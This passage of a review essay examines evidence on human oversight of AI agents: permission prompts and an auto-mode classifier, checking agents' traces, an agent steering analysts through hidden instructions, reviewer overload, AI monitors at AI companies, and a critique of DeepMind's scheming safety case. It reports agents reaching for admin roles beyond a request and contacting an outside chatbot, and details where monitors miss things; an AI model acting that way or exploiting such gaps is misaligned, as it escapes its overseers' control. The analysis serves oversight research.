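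The study used "clearly dangerous" commands, but many dangerous commands in real use are less obvious. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role that gave full administrative control of the account, and the classifier stopped it. To catch this, a person would have had to know what the role allowed and compare it with the request. People would probably catch a smaller share of commands like this than the 13.6% they caught in the study.

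Subtle commands would be harder for the classifier too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic attacks designed to evade it. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. No people reviewed the same attacks, so we can't tell from those figures whether the classifier's advantage over human reviewers grows or shrinks when the danger is less obvious.

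Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many of its subscribers. It had built the classifier and had a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions were safe. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or break down the results by type, so outsiders can't check whether the choice of commands favoured the classifier. That choice is unlikely to explain the entire gap of 75 percentage points, but an independent replication that reported both error rates would be much better evidence.

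The results also cover only one way of involving people, asking them about many routine actions. People might pay more attention to each action if a system asked about only the five riskiest in a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if people review more carefully when they know the stakes are high, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

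### Checking an agent's finished work

When an agent works alone, its user gets back a finished answer and a trace, a record of what the agent planned and did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces to find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser to answer questions and run errands.

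In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's existing interface and ran three tasks at once. The interface lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots and a live view of the browser. Among the attempts that finished, participants and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from annual aquarium passes.

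Most of the errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer. Another participant said, "I'm just gonna trust it," even though they saw that the agent wasn't using the official website.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries for the second study. Its 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. Each summary came with two wrong answers and one right one.

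| Summary | What it shows | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | The answer and its justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification may look best because its tasks were easier, since the researchers used different tasks with each summary. The percentages imply only 23 judgments of wrong answers per summary, so the gap between 39% and 65% is six judgments. Participants also spent the longest with the specification, which could explain some of the gain.

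The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the existing trace and four with a new interface, and the researchers balanced the order and the tasks. Half of the answers were wrong. The new interface kept the trace but added requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a question mark meant that this was unknown, and a cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

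The table shows the results. The counts in the first two rows are worked out from the published averages.

| | Existing trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| All judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
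| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of errors with both interfaces. The rise in accuracy comes from two fewer false alarms, which could easily be chance. Participants caught errors about 15% faster with the new interface, but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer.

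With the existing trace, participants were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but with the new interface they were about equally sure of both. Having a colleague recheck every approval the reviewer felt unsure about would catch some errors with the existing trace but would be little use with the new interface. The finding needs replication because it rests on 11 mistaken acceptances with each interface.

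### Why faster checks were no more accurate

The new interface helped participants find the evidence behind each of the agent's claims more quickly, but that evidence came from the agent's own trace. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the trace even when it was wrong, so if the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. These ticks can increase a reviewer's confidence without giving them a new way to spot a false one.

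A trace also makes it hard to see what the agent failed to do. In one task, the agent had to find Isabelle Adjani's highest-rated film under two hours long and available from a particular online service. It answered that no film met the criteria, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. Checking the listed steps more quickly won't reveal a film that the agent overlooked. Several participants wondered whether the agent had missed better sources, and one in the second study complained that citations forced people to follow the agent's path.

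Participants often checked the parts easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere. They also mistook a sensible plan for a correct result, but an agent can choose sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them. In the second study, a participant accepted a wrong answer because "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

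The experiment's setting may have hidden a benefit of the new design. Participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which could have made accuracy similar with both interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Reviewers who rely on the interface alone might catch more errors with the new design, or fewer if they trust the ticks.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that an automated version of their interface would also make mistakes. The agent in the third study ran on GPT-5, and newer agents make fewer errors. But if the remaining errors are harder to spot, people might catch fewer than the 54% they caught here.

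### Decisions with no single right answer

Whether a film meets the criteria has a definite answer, but much of what agents do requires judgment, such as choosing how to measure success. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) questions the usual assumption that experts still make these decisions when they hand the rest of the work to an agent.

In the trial behind that article, 50 analysts spent about an hour using Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted an increase of about 3–4% but hadn't defined productivity. Before the final recommendation, the analysts faced four decisions, each with two defensible options (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

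| Decision | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time | Compare levels, adjusting for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Farms that enrolled | All members |
| How to weight farms | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

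The coin flip lets researchers measure deference without knowing which option is better. Suppose 70% of analysts would choose yield per hectare if they ignored the agent. The coin flip should split them into two similar groups, so about 70% of each group would choose it, whichever option their agent favoured. Analysts would then agree with their agent about 70% of the time in one group and 30% in the other, which averages to half the time. If they agree much more often than that, the agent must be influencing them, however popular either option is.

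The size of the influence is the difference between the groups:

effect of the leaning = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that analysts followed the agent's leaning 86% of the time across four analytical decisions, with a difference of 72 percentage points between the groups. If few analysts reacted against the agent, its leaning determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, analysts would have chosen the same option whichever way the agent leaned, and half of those choices matched its leaning by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points.

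The Durham police officers' frequent agreement with their risk tool could have come from both relying on the same facts. That can't explain this result, because a coin flip doesn't depend on any facts about the farms.

Having formed an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with the side they had taken, 60% switched, which was 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. This means that few would have switched if the agent had not disagreed.

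The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent probably affected the recommendation indirectly, by influencing the earlier choices. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) explains that each of the four choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to put it above or below the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

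### What the analysts' explanations left out

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 15% figure doesn't show that the other analysts were hiding the agent's influence or were unaware of it. People who have to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for it and don't say who suggested them. The analysts' sense of ownership may also be partly accurate, since they may have drawn their own conclusions from an estimate the agent had shaped. But their explanations are a poor measure of influence. An employer who read them would find sound reasons and, in most cases, no sign that an agent with different instructions would have led the same person to defend the opposite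 choice.

The trial also can't distinguish analysts who weighed the agent's argument and found it convincing from those who accepted it to save time. KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which suggests that many didn't weigh the argument much. Researchers could investigate this by randomising the quality of the agent's arguments as well as the side it takes. Analysts who followed weak arguments as often as strong ones would probably not be judging them on their merits.

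### When following the agent is reasonable

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who accepted the agent's suggestion didn't make an error. An analyst without a firm view still has to choose, and accepting a reasonable suggestion leaves more time to catch mistakes that matter. A miss rate doesn't apply to these decisions because neither option was wrong.

The agent may have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. However, only 11 people worked without the agent, so the 55% represents six people. According to 新智元, these 11 had chosen not to use AI, so they may have differed from the other 50 in skill or motivation.

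Deference causes more trouble when many people use the same agent. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when researchers gave it no leaning. If analysts followed such an agent in 86% of decisions, and each decision were independent, about 55% of analysts would make the same four analytical choices as the agent. Without an agent, and with each option equally likely, only about 6% would match any particular set of four choices. A board that commissioned three separate analyses could mistake the agent's influence for independent agreement among experts.

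Several features of the trial may have increased the effect. The agent was told to argue for one side and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in data analysis. People might defer less in a field they know well. IT之家 reports that experience, education and self-rated skill did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

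Herdağdelen and colleagues want ways to measure deference and help experts recognise it. One proposed remedy is for the agent to give the best argument for each option. Another is for it to ask for the user's view before giving its own, but this may not be enough on its own, because many analysts abandoned a position they had already taken, as did some participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

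An organisation could run such an experiment on its own staff's work by randomising which of two options the agent favours, provided both are acceptable. With 100 decisions, split evenly between the two versions, the margin of error on the effect could be about 20 percentage points either way, and larger if only a few people made the decisions. That sample would be enough to detect an effect of 72 points, but comparing two departments would take more data.

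### What each design can establish

Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to report on a company's sales. The agent asks to upload customer records to a public website, leaves one region out of the total, and decides to report the median sale instead of the average. The upload would be dangerous whatever the report says, the total is wrong, and the choice of the median is debatable. The three designs suit different parts of the supervisor's job.

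| | Planted command | Controlled study of finished answers | Randomised leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 | 12 | 50 |
| What people judged | An action before it ran | An answer after the agent had finished | Choices during the work |
| Source of the test cases | A dangerous command swapped into a prompt | The agent's own right and wrong answers | A coin flip between defensible options |
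| What the results measure | Detection rate | Detection and false alarm rates | Influence of the agent's preference |

The experiment with the planted command gave the most precise result, and it shows that a person's approval can be very weak evidence that a command is safe. It can't show whether people would catch the mistakes agents make when nobody has tampered with the prompt. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used an agent's own mistakes and included correct answers, so their design can distinguish better detection from a greater tendency to object. But they had only 24 judgments of wrong answers for each interface, and they would need about 380 independent ones to estimate a detection rate of 54% to within five percentage points.

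The randomised trial gives strong evidence that the agent caused the analysts' choices, but following the agent less often wouldn't necessarily improve those choices. An analyst who always did the opposite would be just as dependent on it. The trial is most relevant when an organisation relies on a person's signature as evidence of independent judgment, because checking for errors wouldn't reveal that the agent had made a defensible choice for that person.

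Someone who does well on one of these tests may not do well on the others. The supervisor might reject the upload because it is obviously dangerous, miss the absent region because the trace looks orderly, and never consider reporting the average. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions, which gives some reason to expect uneven results. Giving the same people all three tests would show how closely the skills are related.

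## Workload records: how much people review, and how fast

Most experiments give reviewers a fixed set of items and enough time to finish them. In the workplace, AI agents keep producing requests even if nobody has dealt with the earlier ones. Logs of this work can show how much people review and how quickly, but they seldom show how well people review.

### When requests arrive faster than people can review them

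Suppose three reviewers approve requests from a company's AI agents, and a careful review takes four minutes. Each reviewer can handle 15 requests an hour, so together they can handle 45. If the agents send 60 an hour, the queue grows by 15 every hour. After an eight-hour day, 120 requests are waiting, and a new one waits two hours and 40 minutes.

The general formula is:

share of reviewers' time needed = (requests per hour × minutes per review) ÷ (60 × number of reviewers)

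Here it gives 240 ÷ 180, or 133%. Anything above 100% means a queue that grows without limit. A share below 100% can still mean long waits, because requests come in bursts. For one reviewer, with requests that arrive at random and reviews that vary widely in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = average minutes per review × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time that the work needs. With four-minute reviews, the average wait is 16 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 76 minutes at 95%. An agent gets nothing done while it waits, so the company has a reason to hurry the reviewer or stop asking for approval.

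Hiring two more people would solve the problem in the example, since five reviewers would be busy 80% of the time. But the company would need another five if it doubled the number of agents. Instead of hiring, it can have people spend less time on each request, review only a sample, or use an AI monitor to choose which requests people see. The table compares these options for the original three reviewers, keeping them busy 80% of the time. It assumes that a four-minute review catches 80% of harmful requests and that a reviewer who hasn't yet noticed the harm is equally likely to notice it in any given minute.

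| Option | Requests reviewed per hour | Minutes per review | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything faster | 60 | 2.4 | 62% |
| Review a random sample | 36 | 4 | 48% |
| Review what an AI monitor selects, if it selects 90% of harmful requests | 36 | 4 | 72% |

The monitor is the best option here, but it would be worse than faster reviews if it selected fewer than about 77% of the harmful requests. The reviewers wouldn't notice this, because they never see the requests it doesn't select. Random sampling catches the fewest harmful requests but shows what all the requests are like, so it makes sense to review a few randomly chosen requests a day from those the monitor didn't select.

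*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this situation "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before a failure gets through. Part of the reason is that reviewers may respond to a backlog by reading faster, which keeps waiting times short and makes the queue look healthy while the detection rate falls.

### What Claude Code users approve

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

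As with overridden medical alerts, the rate alone is weak evidence of that, since nearly all the prompts may be harmless. The comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that users object to some of what Claude proposes. However, people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% isn't a detection rate either.

Time may explain much of the difference. Anthropic says the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 200 prompts a day, spending 30 seconds on each takes 100 minutes, while spending three seconds on each takes ten. Plans presumably come up much less often, so users have time to read them.

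The 97% also leaves out requests that users never see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and some of these rules cover any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts.

The approval rate can be a misleading measure of care when users can turn off prompts. Suppose 50 users approve everything, another 50 approve 94% of prompts, and everyone gets the same number of prompts, so the overall approval rate is 97%. If the 50 who approve everything then turn off the prompts, the rate falls to 94%, which looks like closer scrutiny even though nobody is reading more carefully.

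### Harm under manual and automated approval

Anthropic also compared the harm when people approved actions with the harm in auto mode, where its classifier decides. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

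Harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment with planted commands, this comparison covers real use, but the sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had mostly chosen it. Developers working on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The bias could also go the other way, because auto mode allows longer sessions, in which more can go wrong.

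Comparing only flagged sessions can also make auto mode look safer than manual mode when it isn't. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harm rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%. The two modes are equally safe in this example, but auto mode has a lower rate because the systems flag more of its harmless sessions. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions its systems flagged in each mode, or how many sessions it compared.

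It is also unclear how often a person saw the harmful action in a manual session. Many users had rules that let some commands run without approval, so part of the 6.3% may come from actions that nobody reviewed. That would still be a reason to distrust manual approval as people use it, but the figure would be weaker evidence of how well they judge the prompts they read.

A better test would take users with no strong preference between the modes, randomly assign each to one, and count harmful actions in all their sessions, flagged or not. Graders shouldn't know which mode a session used.

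### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest record of reviewers under growing pressure. It covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged per month.

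The company reached that point after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. More people were also submitting code, so the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of changes per reviewer about doubled. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

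The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The total number of changes also tripled, so the lower percentages don't mean that people reviewed fewer changes. The table converts the percentages to approximate counts for every 100 changes at the start and the corresponding 310 at the end.

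| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

The number of changes that people commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers evidently had a fairly fixed amount of time or energy for detailed review, and most of the extra changes got a quick approval or no human review.

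A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it closely and finding nothing wrong. But it would be surprising if the number of changes that needed no comment had grown just enough to keep each reviewer's number of comments constant.

The company avoided an endless queue by sending a smaller share of changes through detailed review, which hadn't become faster. In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes were taking at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, but this figure later fell. For changes that received a written comment, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. Late in the study, the company also began letting some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

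The share of changes that reversed earlier ones didn't rise, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but acknowledge that these measures miss many defects. Nobody planted errors in the changes, so the detection rate is unknown before and after.

This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools and an explicit target, so the pressure on its reviewers may have been unusually high. But other developers report a similar trend. In the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said that more changes had needed review since AI-written changes became common in their projects.

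### Human review inside AI companies

AI companies rely much more on automated filtering when they monitor their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research, collects the companies' disclosures. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. AI monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week. After further automated filtering and summarising, people read about 50.

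The flags cover one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of all transcripts. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's equivalent disclosure implies that the company's monitors escalated 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding agents' trajectories for human review.

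The companies may divide agents' work into transcripts and trajectories of very different lengths, and escalating something is not the same as reading it, so the figures don't show that OpenAI is ten or a hundred times more thorough. Both figures count only people whose task is to look for misbehaviour, which leaves out engineers who look at their own agents' output in the course of their work.

Reading 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts could be enough if nearly all the flags are false alarms and the filter reliably ranks the worst cases at the top. Reading those 50 can't show that the filter does this. Suppose people instead read 50 randomly chosen flagged transcripts a week for a year and found no serious problem in any of the 2,600. The 95% upper bound on the share of flagged transcripts with a serious problem would be about 0.12%, which still allows for about 115 of them among each week's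 100,000 flagged transcripts. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would be even less informative, because there are at least 500 times as many.

Pistillo and colleagues also consider an emergency in which one incident produces 5,000 flags. If people kept reading 50 a week, they would need nearly two years to get through them. But people could read more than their usual 50. At 15 minutes per transcript, ten people working full time could read 5,000 in about three weeks, which would still be far too slow to stop an agent that was causing damage.

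### From flag to intervention

Pistillo and colleagues divide the time it takes people to stop an agent into three parts: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. OpenAI has disclosed all three for an incident in which an agent used the internet's address lookup system to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that.

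Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after a person opened the case, so a company that reported only how soon someone looked at each flag would have recorded an excellent result. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 900 actions in 2.5 hours. The timings alone don't show whether the reviewer lacked the authority to stop the run, needed that long to understand it, or thought it could safely continue. Recording when the reviewer reached a conclusion and when they asked for the run to stop would help distinguish these explanations.

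Even when someone notices a problem, the response may not fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 31% of them, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. The sample would have excluded runs that a good response had rescued, so the result doesn't show that responses rarely work. But it is a good reason to count corrections separately from flags.

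Response times also depend on what the company expects from its reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI documents that suggest its reviewers should dismiss a flag or pause the agent within 30 minutes. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. A review several days later can reveal a pattern of misbehaviour, but is too late to prevent most of the harm from a single action.

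Averages based on flagged incidents leave out the ones that no monitor flagged. US Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, an incident in April 2026 had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If monitors flag nine incidents within 15 minutes and someone discovers a tenth after 90 days, the median delay is at most 15 minutes and the average is about nine days. A company should report its longest delays as well as the typical one, and say how it looked for incidents its monitors missed.

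### Does supervising agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, following a long stream of output and anticipating side effects. They get tired of approving, stop paying attention and lose track of what the agent is doing. They also lose the skills they need to step in, as Bainbridge warned plant operators would.

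The paper adds that poor oversight could affect the AI itself, because developers often use human feedback to train models. If tired users approve bad actions and developers treat those approvals as good feedback, the next model may learn to take such actions more often.

The argument combines several claims that have different implications. Fatigue should build up during a session and fade with rest. Skill loss should develop over months and persist after a day off. Overload would make people miss more errors even if they were rested and had lost no skill, because they would have too little time for each item.

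In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which is some evidence of fatigue. The 97% approval rate is also consistent with fatigue, but it could equally result from overload or from prompts that are nearly all harmless.

The data from He and colleagues fit overload better than the idea that working with agents wore reviewers down. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month as AI use spread, but that number should have fallen if reviewers were worn down. Reviewers also wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on others of similar size. However, the comments may have become less perceptive. At least a third of the reviewers in April 2026 had not been reviewing code in early 2025, and these new reviewers could have hidden a decline among the others.

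Open-source records point in a similar direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined how often someone other than the author formally reviewed changes to AI-related software at 224 organisations. For changes with no trace of AI, the rate stayed at about 80% from early 2024 onward, so these projects didn't give up on human review in general. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors caused it. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. This would be expected if colleagues can't keep up with them, but the rate doesn't measure how careful the reviews were.

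Some failures may have little to do with fatigue or overload. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising agents kept running tests and inspecting outputs but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, a mistake that a well-rested person with plenty of time could also make.

The data support the claim that people review a smaller share of what agents produce. They only weakly support the claim that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of supervision skill, because the colonoscopy studies disagree and code review logs don't measure skill. These records also don't show whether bad approvals make later models worse.

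An organisation could test this on its own staff by seeding the same kinds of error at different workloads, say 10 requests an hour on some days and 30 on others. Overload would lower the detection rate on busy days from the start of the shift. Fatigue would lower it as the day went on, but it would recover by the next morning. Skill loss would lower the same people's detection rate on quiet mornings over several months, especially among those who use agents most. NASA-TLX ratings could show whether reviewers realise they are overloaded.

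The right remedy depends on whether the problem is fatigue, skill loss or too little time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, helping them keep their skills, and designing agents that slow people down at important moments. Rotation should help with fatigue and practice with skill loss, but neither would give three reviewers enough time to spend four minutes on each request when 60 arrive every hour.

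## What published safety cases say about human reviewers

Developers who expect people to catch an AI system's harmful actions can say so in a safety case, where outsiders can examine the claim. In a 2025 safety case, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One step in their argument depends on how well people notice sabotage.

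### DeepMind's argument

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model had good goals. It argued that even a model with bad goals would lack the ability to cause severe harm, for two reasons:

- To cause severe harm while working inside the company, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
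- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to do harm without the people in charge noticing. One of the stealth tests required the model to find an opportunity for subversion, take it and remove the traces. Situational awareness here means the model's knowledge of what it is and how its developers are running it, not a human supervisor's grasp of events.

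The better human reviewers are at catching sabotage, the more stealth a model needs. DeepMind reasoned that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need similar skill. But if reviewers also miss clumsy sabotage, a model could fail every stealth test and still get harmful code past them.

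DeepMind's conclusion could still hold without this step, because a model with no situational awareness would still lack something it needs. The argument would then depend entirely on the situational awareness tests. Nine of the eleven tests were variations on one task, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish its work without changing a configuration file.

### The external review

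Barrett and colleagues were a team of six with experience in safety engineering, AI governance and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the safety case independently, to avoid influencing one another, and then went through it step by step looking for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step if left unanswered. They also developed "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the evidence does not justify the conclusion, but which don't have to show that the model will cause harm.

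One counter-case concerns human oversight and makes five objections. They do different amounts of damage to DeepMind's premise.

| Objection | Effect on the premise |
|---|---|
| DeepMind doesn't say who reviews the AI's work, who can approve it or how quickly anyone can intervene | Shows that evidence is missing |
| People have caused severe harm despite ordinary oversight | Refutes the premise as a universal rule |
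| AI systems work faster and on a larger scale than people, and may have skills that reviewers can't follow | Weakens the comparison with employees |
| Companies have reasons to oversee AI less closely than people | Casts doubt on an assumption that DeepMind didn't support |
| Reviewers are prone to automation bias, fatigue, time pressure and manipulation | Shows how oversight can fail, but not how often |

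The missing description makes the premise almost impossible to check. DeepMind said the argument applied to "internal deployment", but Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. In a diagram of the argument, DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that oversight works on people. Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat model, worked example or case study in the paper, only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees.

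This would matter less if DeepMind had published the argument only as research. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment, and they judged it by the stricter standard appropriate for such a decision.

### Do the historical examples refute the premise?

Barrett and colleagues give three examples of harm that ordinary oversight failed to prevent. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after the trader Jérôme Kerviel hid unauthorised positions behind fictitious trades.

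DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The CrowdStrike outage refutes the claim as written, but DeepMind's explanation is about deliberate sabotage, and the outage was an accident. The outage shows that review has gaps, but a saboteur would have to find one on purpose.

The accident is still relevant for two reasons. First, Barrett and colleagues understood DeepMind to have deliberately worded its overall conclusion broadly, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If they were right, accidents are fair counterexamples to that conclusion. Second, the outage suggests that a saboteur may not need much stealth, since a deliberately faulty change can look like an honest mistake.

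Suppose review and testing stop 99% of harmful changes, and attempts are independent. Someone who submits 100 harmful changes then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A human employee would probably come under suspicion long before the hundredth attempt, but an AI agent might not if its colleagues treat its bugs as routine.

Knight Capital is a weaker example. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", so Barrett and colleagues adopted their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight lost less than half of the $1 billion. The case is more useful as a warning about timing, because a reviewer who took an hour to understand the problem would have been too late.

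The Société Générale case is closest to what DeepMind had in mind, because Kerviel acted deliberately and concealed it. Barrett and colleagues say that none of the three cases involved top human-level covert behaviour. If they are right about Kerviel, his case refutes even the narrower claim about sabotage. DeepMind could answer that a trader who got past a major bank's controls must have been exceptionally skilled. But it never defined "top human-level stealth" precisely, so it could say the same of anyone who succeeded, which would make the claim impossible to disprove.

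None of the examples shows how often oversight fails, because companies rarely publicise the sabotage attempts they stop. Ordinary oversight may stop nearly all such attempts.

### Why an AI agent is not just another employee

Even if oversight worked perfectly on people, DeepMind would still need to show that it works as well on AI. Copies of one model share the same weights, so their mistakes vary less than employees' mistakes do, and a mistake that one reviewer misses may recur in thousands of places at once. A model that is much better at coding than its reviewers might also write harmful code that they can't understand, even if nothing in it is disguised.

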